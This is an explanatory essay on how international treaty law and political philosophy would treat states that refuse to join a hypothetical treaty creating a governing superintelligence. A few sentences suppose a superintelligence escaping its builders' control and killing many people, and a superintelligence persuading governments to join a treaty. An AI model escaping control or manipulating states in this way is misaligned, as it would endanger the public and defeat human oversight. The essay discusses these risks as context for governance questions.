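# States that refuse to join a treaty creating a governing superintelligence

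## The treaty, the steward and the states that stay out

A treaty is a written agreement between states that binds those that consent to it. Most treaties cover something fairly narrow, such as tariffs, fishing or a class of weapon, and leave governing to governments. In principle, a group of states could use a treaty to create a superintelligence, an AI much more capable than humans at practically all cognitive tasks, and give it powers of government. This founding treaty would set the AI's powers, and the AI would be a kind of steward for the states that created it.

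No government has proposed a treaty creating a governing superintelligence, but the idea is worth examining because it raises an old problem in an unusually acute form. Some states would probably refuse to join even if the steward worked exactly as its founders hoped, and the founders would have to decide what the steward may do about them.

### How the arrangement would work

Negotiators would first agree on a text. States would then sign it and ratify it. Ratification is the formal act by which a state consents to be bound, and in many countries it follows a vote in parliament. Once enough states had ratified the treaty, it would enter into force and those states would become its parties. They would then build the steward together, or appoint a system that a company or government had already built.

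The steward's powers to inspect, forbid and enforce matter most to states outside the treaty. Suppose satellite pictures show a large undeclared data centre. The steward demands entry, finds that the operators are training an AI beyond the size the treaty allows, and orders them to stop. The government refuses, so the steward tells the treaty's parties to stop selling that country chips. If this fails, it disables the machines itself or calls on the parties' armed forces. The government has agreed to terms that allow these steps only if its country joined the treaty.

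The steward could be designed to decide more or less of this alone. In a modest version, it would investigate and recommend, and a council of human representatives would vote. In a stronger version, its orders would take effect at once, and the parties could undo them only by amending the treaty. Both versions are called a "steward", but a government might accept the modest one and find the stronger one intolerable.

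### Four kinds of unwilling state

The case for acting against a state that does not obey the steward depends on which of four positions the state is in.

Lawyers call any state that is not a party to a treaty a third state in relation to it. A holdout is a third state that the founders invited to join and that refused. It may never have signed the treaty, just as India, Pakistan and Israel never signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, the main agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons.

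A holdout may have signed the treaty but not ratified it. The United States signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, but its Senate rejected it three years later. Signing shows that a government intends to join, and until it makes clear that it will not, the law of treaties requires only that it not defeat the treaty's purpose. A signatory that was secretly finishing its own superintelligence would have trouble reconciling that with this duty. But a state that has signed without ratifying has not agreed to obey the steward, so it is as much a holdout as a state that never signed.

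Withdrawal is different because a state that leaves had agreed to the treaty, including its terms for leaving. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group, published a draft treaty against superintelligence in November 2025. According to MIRI's *Summary* of the draft, a state must give twelve months' notice to withdraw. During those months, the treaty's institutions may take steps to ensure that the state does not keep the capacity to pursue superintelligence, and the state must cooperate. A founding treaty could copy this clause, but once the notice ran out, the departing state would be a third state, possibly one that had learned a good deal about how the steward works.

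Finally, a state may join the treaty and cheat. Under the MIRI draft, a party has five days to answer an inquiry. If the treaty's governing council confirms a violation, the council may require closer monitoring or make the party give up hardware. Inspectors may find it hard to catch a cheating state, but existing theory can explain why the treaty binds a state that has joined.

### Why a few holdouts could matter so much

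Most treaties still work when some states stay out. A state outside a trade agreement mainly gives up trade. A state outside a climate agreement adds its own emissions, but the parties' cuts still reduce the total. A treaty founding a governing superintelligence looks more fragile, because a single state outside it could build a rival one.

The people who have thought hardest about states that stay out are those drafting bans on superintelligence. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the full text of the MIRI proposal, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) argue that a halt must cover all countries to be effective. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, it might take around six months for the nearest Chinese company to catch up. If the United States and China paused together without enforcing the halt elsewhere,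 the next closest developer would catch up too, probably in a couple of years. They add that nobody knows how far the present frontier is from superintelligence, so these estimates show how quickly a lead might disappear but are little help in predicting when the danger will arrive.

That reasoning needs adjusting for a steward. Under a ban, the parties stop work while the holdout continues, so any holdout with enough computing power eventually overtakes them. Parties to a founding treaty would have a working superintelligence, and a holdout would start behind it. That advantage might be decisive.

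The steward only helps if it is built before any rival. States can take years to negotiate and ratify a treaty, and a government that dislikes the text could use that time to finish its own system. A rival could also do harm without matching the steward. MIRI's central fear is a superintelligence that escapes its builder's control, and such a system could kill a great many people before a stronger one stopped it. Scher and colleagues also warn that malicious users of AI might develop novel biological weapons. Defending everyone against such a weapon may well be harder than making it, though nobody knows whether attack or defense would have the advantage between two superintelligences.

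Only some holdouts could attempt any of this. Training an advanced AI takes compute (specialised chips and data centres), and very few firms make the essential parts. According to *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (Miotti, 2026), TSMC in Taiwan fabricates nearly all of the most advanced AI chips, the Dutch company ASML builds the lithography machines that TSMC needs, and most of the leading designs come from NVIDIA in the United States. The data centres draw as much power as small cities and are visible from satellites. A state without access to that supply chain could refuse the founding treaty without causing much concern, unless it hosted developers who wanted to escape the steward's rules.

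Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, does not expect this to last. Algorithms are improving and chips are becoming more efficient, so he thinks the resources needed might be too small to monitor within a few years. Large states are also trying to end their dependence on the existing chip supply chain. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said in November 2026 that China was building its own chip industry and was "probably many years behind", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Bessent was defending American export controls at the time and had reason to make the gap sound wide. If Miotti is even roughly right, a refusal that is harmless in the treaty's first year could become dangerous by its tenth, even if the holdout's policy stayed the same.

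### Banning a superintelligence and empowering one

The available model texts are prohibitions. MIRI's 2025 draft would stop the development of superintelligence until it can proceed safely, which MIRI thinks may take decades. Miotti's June 2026 proposal is also a ban, and he sees no technical solution in sight that would keep humans in control of such a system. Both include measures for dealing with states that stay out, ranging from export controls and sanctions to, in MIRI's draft only, narrow attacks on the facilities concerned as a last resort. They are therefore useful evidence about how a coalition might treat such states, but they do not support the idea that a governing AI is acceptable, and on some points they count against it.

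Under the MIRI draft, states keep power. An Executive Council, at first made up of only the United States and China, governs by unanimous consent and oversees a technical body of human officials. The head of that body may change the key limits on AI training in an emergency, but the change lasts at most thirty days unless the council approves it. MIRI restricts the official this tightly even though it believes that humanity's survival is at stake. A treaty founding a governing superintelligence would give a machine far wider discretion than the draft gives this official.

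The founding treaty also differs from a ban in what it demands of outsiders. The parties to a ban want a holdout to refrain from one listed activity, as they do themselves. Under the founding treaty, the holdout would have to accept a ruler whose future orders nobody can list in advance, and the parties would possess what they forbid it to build. A government could reject these terms and still think a ban entirely fair.

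A state might even reject the second treaty because it accepted the first. The opening article of the MIRI draft prohibits parties from developing or deploying superintelligence, with no exception for one that serves the public. If such a ban were in force, a coalition that tried to build a steward would be breaking it, and other states could cite the ban as grounds for acting against the coalition. A state that shares MIRI's fears would see the coalition as the dangerous party, though the founders tend to see the holdout that way. Scher and colleagues report that many experts put the chance of human extinction from future AI at around 10%. Experts disagree widely about this, but a government could refuse to join because of such an estimate without being lawless or greedy.

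MIRI describes its agreement as a way to buy time, partly for research into "the safe design of superhuman minds", so states might still adopt both kinds of treaty, banning superintelligence for a generation and then deciding together to create one. A state that refused to join the second treaty would face a coalition with long experience of inspecting data centres and tracking chips.

### What governments said in 2026

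Governments have not debated a steward, but in the autumn of 2026 many took positions on human control of AI that bear on it. On 21 September, as leaders gathered for the UN General Assembly, the President of the Republic of Finland published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), signed by 22 leaders and ministers from the European Commission and twenty countries, including Germany, Canada, Australia, Kenya, South Africa, Singapore and Türkiye. The signatories declared that "AI must remain under human direction, oversight and control." They also asked UN members to explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI systems cross certain capability thresholds. These governments are therefore open to a new world body for AI, but they want people to run it. No one from the United States or China had signed the call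 at its launch.

The next day President Trump told the General Assembly that the United States rejected any attempt to construct a "globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Borenstein's Associated Press report *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?* (2026). Trump calls the technology "super intelligence", or SI, and officials in his administration have adopted the term. They use it for AI in general, whether or not a system surpasses humans. Earlier that day the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, had warned that humans were handing over more and more power to machines and had called for a multilateral framework to manage the risks, according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026).

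Trump's refusal still left room for some kinds of deal. Within the week Washington and Beijing agreed to hold talks on the subject, which the White House said would begin by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). But in Shenzhen on 19 November Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders that he opposed "anything to control and stifle SI", while granting that it had "some bad elements" in need of careful management (IANS, 2026, *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks*).

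Xi Jinping met Trump in the same city that day and said the two countries should work together to ensure that AI always remains under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). After returning home, Bessent said the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions, and that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". Xinhua's report of the meeting doesn't mention this agreement, so the claim depends on Bessent's account.

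If Trump and Xi meant what they said, both would probably refuse a founding treaty, for partly different reasons. Trump objects to international control in principle, and a steward would be its most complete form. Xi's formula allows a strong international regime, but hardly one headed by an AI. The understanding that Bessent described would by itself stop a steward from ordering a major attack on a holdout unless a person took part in the decision.

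These politicians were talking about the AI of 2026, and their successors may think differently. A founder could also reply that the modest version of the steward, with a human council above it, does leave AI under human control. That reply is somewhat convincing, but this version of the steward lacks much of what would make it a government.

The refusals would matter a great deal if they lasted. Scher and colleagues describe the United States and China as the centres of most frontier AI development, and they rely on a coalition led by those two to draw in nearly everyone else. A founding treaty without them would leave out the strongest AI developers, and its parties might have no superintelligence to appoint. The statements of 2026 make the two states best able to build a rival at least as likely to hold out as the small, isolated state people usually picture.

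### Three separate questions about a holdout

Suppose the founders succeed anyway, the steward exists, and some capable state has refused to join. One question is whether the founding treaty legally binds that state. By default, under the third-state rule, a treaty creates neither duties nor rights for a state outside it without that state's consent. The dispute is over how far any exception reaches.

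The law does not settle whether the steward may rightly constrain the holdout, which is a question of political morality. A state can do something so dangerous that others are justified in stopping it, even if it breaks no legal duty. But that justification does not by itself give them authority over the state, meaning the right to give orders it has a duty to obey.

The remaining question is whether the steward can constrain the holdout at all, and how much harm that would do. Most of the evidence comes from past attempts by states to bring in or restrain governments that stayed outside a treaty or defied the United Nations. Some of those governments had nuclear weapons, or a protector that did, and a sound legal and moral case for acting against them was not enough to make action possible.

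## The rule that a treaty does not bind states outside it

Under the third-state rule, the founding treaty would not oblige a holdout to obey the steward. The rule goes back to Roman contract law, in which an agreement could neither burden nor benefit people who had not made it. Lawyers still quote the maxim, *pacta tertiis nec nocent nec prosunt*. The modern rule is in Articles 34 to 38 of the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), a treaty about how states make, interpret and end treaties.

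The International Law Commission, a UN body of jurists, drafted most of that text. Its commentary on the *Draft Articles on the Law of Treaties* (1966) bases the rule on "the sovereignty and independence of States" as well as on Roman law, and sovereignty is probably the more important basis. Within a country, a legislature can bind people who haven't signed a contract. States have no legislature above them, so if treaties could bind outsiders, any group of states could make law for the rest by agreeing among themselves. The Commission's members disagreed about whether a treaty can give outsiders rights, but they all agreed that a treaty alone never creates duties for a non-party.

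### The cases behind the rule

Much of the law comes from the Permanent Court of International Justice, the predecessor of the International Court of Justice. Its 1926 decision in *Certain German Interests in Upper Silesia* partly concerned a nitrate factory at Chorzów, which Germany had sold to a private company before the area passed to Poland. Poland took over the factory and argued that the sale had broken the 1918 armistice and a later protocol, which limited what Germany could do with its assets. The Court ruled that Poland was not a party to either agreement and so could not rely on them.

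Unlike Poland, which was trying to claim a right, Switzerland was trying to keep one in the Free Zones case, which ended in 1932. Treaties of 1815 and 1816 required France to keep its customs posts back from the border near Geneva so that the city could trade freely with the countryside that supplied its food. The victors of the First World War later declared, in Article 435 of the Treaty of Versailles, that these arrangements no longer suited present conditions. France argued that the article had abolished the zones, but Switzerland was not a party to the treaty. In a note to France in May 1919, Switzerland had accepted the article on conditions and refused to agree to abolish the zones. The Court held that Article 435 bound Switzerland only to the extent that Switzerland had accepted it in the note, and France had to pull its customs line back.

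Soviet Russia did not belong to the League of Nations, and in 1923 the Permanent Court of International Justice declined to give an opinion on its dispute with Finland over Eastern Carelia after Russia refused to take part. Poland had signed a 1921 convention on navigable rivers but had not ratified it, and in 1929 the court would not apply the convention against Poland in a case about the river Oder. A holdout that signed the founding treaty but did not ratify it would be in Poland's position.

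### Articles 34 to 38

Article 34 states the general rule. Under Article 35, a third state acquires a duty only if the parties meant the clause to create one and the third state expressly accepts it in writing. The Commission saw this arrangement as a second agreement alongside the treaty, and its draft had required only express acceptance. The South Vietnamese delegation at the Vienna conference proposed adding "in writing" because it feared "tendentious interpretation" of officials' spoken statements. Rozakis's *Treaties and Third States* (1975) reports that the amendment passed by only 44 votes to 19, with 31 abstentions.

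Rozakis, a Greek jurist, regarded the writing requirement as a sharp break with earlier law. If he was right, the requirement may not protect a state outside the Convention, such as the United States, which signed it in 1970 but has never ratified it. But the general rule in Article 34 is also customary law, so it protects states that never joined the Convention.

A treaty can give rights to outside states more easily than it can impose duties on them. Suppose the founding treaty promised every country the medicines that the steward designs. Under Article 36, a holdout would acquire a right to them if the parties intended to give it one, and its assent would be presumed until it indicated otherwise. Finland's delegate objected that small foreign ministries could not read every treaty and that their silence might entangle them. Sir Humphrey Waldock, the British jurist who had led the last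 years of the drafting, replied that no state has to use a right and that a state must separately accept any duty that comes with one.

A holdout that uses the right must comply with the conditions attached to it, and founders could exploit this by presenting duties as conditions. A requirement to report side effects is plainly a condition, but a requirement that any country receiving the medicines open its data centres to the steward looks more like a duty. Rozakis admits that the two may be impossible to tell apart in some cases. Where there is real doubt, he would favour the third state by requiring its written acceptance.

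Under Article 37, a holdout that has accepted a duty cannot drop it without the parties' consent, unless both sides agreed otherwise. A government that intends to admit inspectors for only a year, to calm its neighbours, should therefore state that limit in its written acceptance. The parties have more freedom, since they may withdraw a right they gave a holdout unless there is proof that they meant it to be irrevocable. Rozakis reads the article as more protective of holdouts, as though their consent were normally required, but its wording does not support him.

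Article 38 leaves open the possibility that a rule first written in a treaty will later bind states outside the treaty as customary law. Those states would then be bound by custom rather than by the treaty itself.

### Why new and socialist states insisted on consent

Article 38 caused more argument at Vienna than almost any other proposal by the Commission. Many of the countries there had become independent since 1945 and had inherited customary law that older states had made, often to suit themselves. Syria's delegate said there was "no question of imposing upon them customary rules" that they had taken no part in forming, particularly as some had started in treaties that served particular states. The Soviet delegate argued that a customary norm could not bind a state that did not recognise it. Venezuela wanted to delete the article. The conference voted 63 to 14 to keep it, but added Syria's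 phrase "recognized as such".

Rozakis explains the division by what each camp stood to lose. The new and socialist states preferred written treaties, because a government can see what it is accepting, and they distrusted rules inferred from other states' practice. Western governments mostly wanted a rule to bind every state once states in general had recognised it. Syria's phrase satisfied both camps because it doesn't specify who must recognise the rule. Rozakis favoured the strict reading, under which each state must recognise the rule for itself. He expected states to insist less on consent once fear and mistrust between them subsided.

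His reading has not prevailed. Under the conclusions that the International Law Commission adopted in 2018, a customary rule requires widespread and representative practice, but not the consent of each state. Still, the worry behind the strict reading applies well to a steward. The states that pressed for consent in 1969 were mostly weak, and they feared that a powerful group would present its own preferences as law. A coalition with a superintelligence would be more powerful than any group they had in mind. However, judging by what their leaders said in 2026, the first states to rely on the rule for protection could be two powerful ones, the United States and China.

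### Affecting a state without binding it

A coalition can seriously harm a holdout without placing any new duty on it. Its members may refuse to sell to the holdout, close their ports to its ships, or prosecute its citizens for crimes committed on the members' territory.

One useful test is whether each party could lawfully have done the same thing alone before the treaty. If so, the parties can usually agree to do it together, or let a common body do it for them. They cannot give that body a power that none of them had.

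The International Criminal Court is the hardest case for this rule. The Rome Statute of 1998 created it to try individuals for genocide, crimes against humanity, war crimes and aggression. It can generally try someone for a crime committed in a party's territory even if their own state never joined. The United States, which is not a party, has objected since the negotiations that this amounts to binding outsiders. In 2020 the Court's appeals judges authorised an investigation in Afghanistan, a party, that covered alleged crimes by American personnel. The United States responded by sanctioning the prosecutor. The Court issued arrest warrants for Vladimir Putin in 2023 and Benjamin Netanyahu in 2024, although neither Russia nor Israel is a party.

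The Court's defenders reply that Afghanistan's own courts could have tried an American for torture committed in Kabul, so Afghanistan could let an international court do so. The United States itself acquires no duty to arrest anyone or hand over documents, because the general duty to cooperate falls only on parties. Their argument seems right for an ordinary soldier. Critics, including the American legal scholar Madeline Morris, answer that trying someone for carrying out official policy means judging the state. On their view, a state's power to punish foreigners for local crimes does not cover such cases when the state delegates it to an international court.

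The argument is harder to make for heads of state. Under customary law, a serving head of state is immune from other countries' criminal courts, so Ukraine could not have tried Putin while he was in office. The Court's judges have held that this immunity does not apply before an international court. If they are right, the parties have together created a power that none of them had alone. The parties were more cautious about aggression, the crime closest to state policy. The Court cannot try nationals of non-parties for it unless the Security Council refers the case.

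A steward's founders could model its jurisdiction on the Court's ordinary jurisdiction. The steward could then try a holdout's engineers for breaking into a data centre in a party's territory, but the founders could not oblige the holdout to surrender them. Under this precedent, the steward would also have no jurisdiction over a training run that takes place entirely within the holdout's territory and harms nobody elsewhere.

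### Custom and the persistent objector

The most familiar way for a treaty's rules to bind states outside it is by becoming customary law. After the Second World War, the Nuremberg tribunal held that the Hague rules on land warfare had come to bind states generally. The steward's founders might hope that a limit on AI training would come to bind outsiders in the same way.

The International Court set a demanding test for when a treaty rule becomes custom in its North Sea Continental Shelf judgment of 1969. Denmark and the Netherlands wanted to divide the seabed by a method in a 1958 convention that West Germany had signed but not ratified. The Court held that the method had not become custom. Under its test, a treaty rule must be suitable as a general rule of law. State practice, including that of states "whose interests are specially affected", must be extensive and virtually uniform, and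 states must follow the rule because they believe the law requires it.

With advanced AI, the specially affected states would include those able to build it. If one of them stayed outside the treaty and kept training larger systems, its conduct would count heavily against the existence of a rule. The founders' own conduct would too, since their running a superintelligence is poor evidence that states regard having one as unlawful. States might be more likely to accept a narrower rule that the coalition could follow itself, such as a ban on training systems above a certain size without outside testing.

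Even then, a holdout might be exempt as a persistent objector, a state that opposed a customary rule while it was forming and has opposed it ever since. Norway made this argument to the International Court of Justice in its Fisheries case against Britain. In 1951 the Court accepted that a supposed ten-mile limit for closing bays would not have applied to Norway, which had always opposed it. In the Asylum case a year earlier, the Court had declined to apply an alleged Latin American custom to Peru, partly because Peru had repudiated it.

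Rozakis cites the scholar Holloway, who thought an objection works only if other states recognise it or at least acquiesce. The Commission's 2018 conclusions do not include that condition, but they do require the state to object clearly, tell other states and keep objecting. Refusing to join the founding treaty might not be enough, since a state can dislike a treaty but accept one of its rules. A careful holdout would object to the specific rule and start before the rule has formed, because it cannot opt out afterwards.

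### Treaties said to hold against everyone

Some jurists have argued that certain treaties create an "objective regime" that binds every state from the start. The usual examples are treaties that neutralise or demilitarise a territory or open a canal to all ships, and the Antarctic Treaty of 1959, which reserves a continent for peaceful purposes. A treaty creating a governing superintelligence might look like a more ambitious version of these, because the states that made it would claim to act for everyone.

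Waldock tried to put the idea into the Convention in 1964, but his proposal was more modest than its name suggests. It covered only regimes for a particular region, waterway or similar area, and any state with territorial authority over the area had to be a party or consent. Other states would have a fixed period to object, and silence would count as acceptance. According to the United Nations (1964) record of the Commission's debate, Waldock had not explained this by saying that such treaties have "semi-legislative" force, an explanation that a speaker said would have been almost impossible to adopt at that stage in the international community's development. In the French version of the record, Antonio de Luna, who supported the proposal, described its subject as a localised regime with an aim of general interest.

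Most of the Commission still rejected it. Some members did not deny that a treaty's rules can come to hold against all states, but they attributed this to custom or to the ordinary law on rights for third states. The Commission doubted that most governments would accept a special category and "decided to leave this question aside".

Waldock's draft would not have given the steward power over a holdout even if the Commission had adopted it. The steward's regime would cover the holdout's own territory, so the draft would have required the holdout's consent. The holdout could also have defeated the presumption of acceptance by objecting in time.

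### Peremptory norms

Even a persistent objector is bound by a peremptory norm, which Article 53 of the Vienna Convention defines as one that states as a whole accept as a norm "from which no derogation is permitted". The bans on genocide, slavery and aggression are generally accepted examples. Not every state has to accept a norm for it to become peremptory, so in principle a norm against uncontrolled superintelligence could bind a state that rejected it. But states have accepted no such norm about AI. It would need overwhelming support, which a split between the major AI powers would probably prevent.

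For now, peremptory norms are a greater danger to the founders. A treaty that conflicts with one is void, and the parties cannot save it by cutting out the offending clause. The Commission's members suggested, as an obvious example, a treaty that contemplates using force in breach of the UN Charter. A 1967 report for the organisation now called AALCO, the legal consultative body of Asian and African states, contains much the same view about agreements to plan a war of aggression. If the founding treaty required the steward to attack any state that refused to join, that clause could void the whole treaty, even between the states that wanted it.

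### The UN Charter and the Reparation opinion

Founders might cite the UN Charter as a precedent for binding non-members. Under Article 2(6), the UN "shall ensure" that non-members act in accordance with Charter principles as far as international peace requires. Some jurists have read this as imposing duties on non-members. Rozakis disagrees, and thinks the pressure on them in such cases is social and political unless they have consented in some way.

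State practice partly supports him. When the Security Council imposed sanctions on Rhodesia in 1966, Switzerland, then outside the UN, denied that the sanctions bound it and restricted trade by its own decision. The clause's wording also supports him, because it places the duty on the organisation rather than on non-members. Non-members must obey the ban on force anyway, because it is customary law. If a founding treaty copied the clause, no comparable body of customary law would bind the states outside it.

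The International Court's Reparation opinion of 1949 looks more promising. In September 1948, members of an extremist group assassinated the UN's mediator, Count Folke Bernadotte, in Jerusalem. The General Assembly asked whether the UN could bring a claim against the responsible government even if that government, like Israel's at the time, was not a member. The Court answered that the fifty states that founded the UN, representing the vast majority of the international community, had the power to create a body with "objective international personality", one that exists legally even for states outside it.

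A steward with enough founders might gain the same status. It could then demand compensation from a holdout whose agents had sabotaged its machines, but this would not give it a right to issue orders to the holdout. The Court recognised a right to bring claims, and any duty enforced that way had to come from law that already bound the state concerned. The Court also relied on the number of founders. A treaty without the United States and China would have a weaker case, though the opinion set no minimum number.

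### Security Council decisions

A holdout has probably joined one treaty that can oblige it to act against its will, the UN Charter. Nearly every state belongs to the UN, and members agree in Article 25 to carry out the Security Council's decisions. The Council's orders to a member are consistent with the third-state rule because the member consented to the system when it joined. Rozakis explains majority decisions in international organisations the same way.

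Most Council decisions deal with a particular crisis, but in April 2004 the Council adopted something close to general legislation. Resolution 1540 requires all states to pass and enforce laws against terrorists and other non-state groups acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and to control the materials involved. It has no end date, and it covers states that never joined the treaties on those weapons, without making them parties. If the Council found a threat to peace, it could adopt a similar resolution on AI, which might require every state to license large training runs and secure the most dangerous models.

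Such a decision by the Security Council needs nine votes out of fifteen, and under Article 27 any of the five permanent members (the United States, China, Russia, France and Britain) can block it. The veto protects these five and any state that one of them wants to protect. The Council could therefore do a great deal about a mid-sized holdout without that protection, but very little about the states most able to build a rival superintelligence.

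It is also doubtful that the Council could give the steward standing power to issue binding orders. The Council has created tribunals and run territories through UN officials, but lawyers who accept such delegation generally expect it to keep overall control. The Council can also authorise force, which raises separate problems.

### A holdout frightened into joining

Some governments would give way once the steward existed. Whether their consent then counted would depend on what had frightened them.

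Before the League of Nations, a treaty was valid even if one side had signed under threat of invasion. Under Article 52 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty is void if it results from a threat or use of force that violates the principles of the UN Charter. The *Draft Articles* commentary applies the rule equally when a single state is forced into a treaty with many parties. The treaty would remain in force among the willing parties, but the coerced state would legally remain outside it, even though it had signed.

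The Commission deliberately made the effect of coercion severe. A state that discovers it was deceived can lose its right to complain if it carries on as if the treaty were valid. A coerced state keeps that right even if it does the same, but it cannot choose to keep only the clauses it likes. The Commission wanted the victim to be completely free to decide about the treaty again, so a state that still wished to belong would have to give new consent.

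Some members of the Commission wanted Article 52 to cover economic pressure as well, including "a threat to strangle the economy of a country". The Commission chose to refer only to force that violates the Charter, and left the exact scope to practice. A group of mostly developing states tried again at Vienna, but had to settle for a separate declaration condemning economic and political coercion. If a holdout joined because it could no longer buy chips, its consent would therefore probably be valid. If it joined because the steward had threatened to destroy its data centres, its consent would be void, unless the attack would have been lawful, for instance as self-defence.

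The difficult case is a government that gives in because it knows what the steward could do, although nobody has threatened it. Fear of a stronger neighbour has never been enough to void a treaty, and a coalition could truthfully say that it had issued no threat. Threats can also be hard to prove. In 1972 Iceland told the International Court of Justice that it had made a 1961 fisheries agreement with Britain under pressure from the Royal Navy. The Court agreed that a treaty made under threat of force is void, but in 1973 it rejected Iceland's complaint as vague and unsupported by evidence.

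A superintelligence might not need threats if it could persuade states to join. Under Article 49, a state may invalidate its consent if the fraudulent conduct of "another negotiating State" led it to join. The Commission's commentary extends this to false statements and other deceitful proceedings. But the steward is not a state, so the holdout would have to show that one of the parties was responsible for the deception. The Convention has no remedy for honest persuasion by a much cleverer negotiator. Its drafters assumed that ministers and diplomats would negotiate for both sides.

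Article 75 covers the narrower case of an aggressor state. After a war of aggression, other states may want to impose terms, such as disarmament, on the defeated aggressor without its consent. Several governments raised this with the Commission, which decided by a majority to add a reservation. Under it, the rest of the Convention does not affect any obligation that an aggressor incurs through measures taken in conformity with the Charter.

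Article 75 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties is of limited use to founders because it preserves obligations that arise under the UN Charter but creates no new power to impose them. Founders would usually still need the Security Council to act, and any permanent member could veto that. The holdout must also have committed aggression, which the UN's 1974 definition describes as using armed force against another state, so training a dangerous AI at home does not qualify. But if a holdout invaded its neighbour and lost, the Council could require it to accept the steward's inspectors as part of the settlement.

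### Five clauses and one holdout

The rules are easier to judge when applied to particular clauses. Suppose the founding treaty has five clauses that apply to "all states", and one capable state, a UN member with its own data centres, has refused to join.

The first clause lets the steward inspect any data centre in the world. But entering the holdout's buildings or computer systems without permission would violate its sovereignty, and the parties could not give the steward a right of entry that they did not have themselves. The steward could still watch by satellite, which requires no consent, and inspect data centres that the holdout's companies rent in a party's territory. Parties could also require their chip makers to sell only to buyers who accept monitoring by contract, but the holdout could forbid its companies to sign such contracts. If the holdout wanted to reassure others, it could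 accept inspection in writing, perhaps for a fixed period and at named sites.

A treaty ban on large training runs would not by itself bind the holdout. The ban could become customary law, though the holdout would certainly object, and a Council resolution could impose something similar. The parties could also forbid their own citizens and companies to work on such a run anywhere. Independently of the founding treaty, the holdout has a duty not to knowingly let others use its territory to injure another state. In the Corfu Channel case of 1949, the International Court held Albania responsible for mines that damaged British warships in its waters, because Albania must have known of the mines and gave no warning. A holdout might break this duty if it knew a developer was about to release a system able to attack foreign power grids and did nothing. But the duty concerns harm to others, and it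 would be a stretch to read it as a ban on large training runs as such.

The steward could not tax people and companies inside the holdout on what they earn there, but a party to the treaty could tax the profits that the holdout's companies make in the party's market and pass the money to the steward. Attempts to charge for activity outside a state's territory tend to provoke objections from other states, even when a court approves. In 2012 the European Union began charging foreign airlines for the carbon emissions of whole flights to and from its airports, including the parts over other countries. The EU's court had ruled that this was legal because the airlines chose to land there. China, India and the United States objected strongly, and within a year the EU suspended the charge for most long-distance flights.

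A clause denying chips to the holdout would work best. A state has no general duty to trade. In 1986 the International Court of Justice held that the American embargo on Nicaragua did not breach the customary rule against intervention, although it did violate a treaty of friendship between the two countries. The parties would therefore need to check their own trade agreements with the holdout, including the rules of the World Trade Organization and their security exceptions. They could also attach conditions to chips they sold elsewhere, but they could not oblige another state outside the treaty to stop selling chips it made itself.

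The last clause requires every state to obey the steward. Custom is a poor source for this duty, because it consists of general rules that states already follow, and the duty would be to follow whatever the steward decided in the future. Nothing in the Reparation opinion supports the duty, and a Council resolution could at most endorse particular orders. A holdout could accept the duty in writing under Article 35, but it would then have effectively joined the treaty, probably without a vote in any council the parties had kept for themselves.

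## Whether a steward can have authority over states that never consented

A founder could accept all of a holdout's legal rights and still think that the holdout has a moral duty to follow the steward's orders. States made the law of treaties long before anyone could build a machine that endangered them all, and a rule that works for fishing agreements may be a poor guide to superintelligence.

Someone who sees a stranger strike a match at a petrol pump may be justified in knocking it out of his hand, but that doesn't give her authority over him. If she had authority, he would have to obey even orders he thought mistaken. Philosophers call a reason to obey "content-independent" if it holds whether or not the order is a good one. In *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, Buchanan and Keohane (2006) include such reasons in their definition of legitimacy, by which they mean the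 right to rule. By their definition, an institution has that right if its agents are morally justified in making rules and trying to secure compliance, and if the people subject to the rules have content-independent reasons to follow them, or at least not to interfere.

The argument from danger to authority has five premises:

1. A holdout can gravely endanger everyone.
2. Only a common authority can prevent this.
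3. States therefore have a duty to submit to one.
4. Others may enforce that duty.
5. The steward is the right authority.

Philosophers have long used arguments with this structure to justify the state. Replacing individuals with states creates problems at almost every step of the argument.

### How dangerous a holdout is, and what would stop it

In *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes based his case for government partly on how easily people can kill one another. He wrote that "the weakest has strength enough to kill the strongest", by a secret plot or by joining with others, so nobody is safe merely by being strong. States have never been equal in this way. Luxembourg, for example, cannot destroy China. Hobbes also thought that rivalry between kings caused less misery than rivalry between individuals without a government, because each king protected his subjects' work.

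The best defence of the first premise is that a superintelligence could make states equal in Hobbes's sense. A fairly small country with enough compute might build a system that escaped its control and killed people on every continent. This could happen without any malice on the country's part, and outsiders could not verify that its intentions were good.

The premise covers only a few capable states and a few kinds of work, though, so many holdouts fall outside it. A state without advanced chips cannot endanger everyone in this way, and refusing to join does not make it more dangerous than a treaty member with the same equipment. Founders may answer that, if Miotti is right, such a state could become dangerous within a few years. That is a reason to watch it, but a duty to obey can hardly rest on a danger it might pose later.

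Those states might deal with the danger by agreement, without any authority above them. Guzman's *Against Consent* (2012) explains why agreement often fails even when the world as a whole would gain. Guzman imagines a state whose factories pollute its neighbour. Suppose that cleaner factories would cost the first state $3 billion and save the second $5 billion. This change would be a Kaldor-Hicks improvement, because the gains exceed the losses, but not a Pareto improvement, because the polluter would lose. The polluter will refuse unless its neighbour pays it something between those two sums. Two states can probably strike that bargain. With nearly two hundred, bargaining becomes slow and expensive, and any of them can hold out for a larger payment. A rule that binds states only by consent therefore favours the status quo.

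If two governments disagree about whether a training run is safe and have no common judge, each keeps the right to protect itself by its own strength. Hobbes considered this a condition of war, even when nobody is fighting.

But an institution can judge training runs without governing. The MIRI draft relies on human inspectors and a council of states, and if that arrangement worked, nobody would have reason to accept a ruler because of the danger. Lefkowitz (2016) makes a related argument about global government in general in *Democracy, Legitimacy, and Global Governance*. He argues that people in different countries do not yet depend on one another so much that treating each other justly requires a common legal order that substantially erodes state sovereignty.

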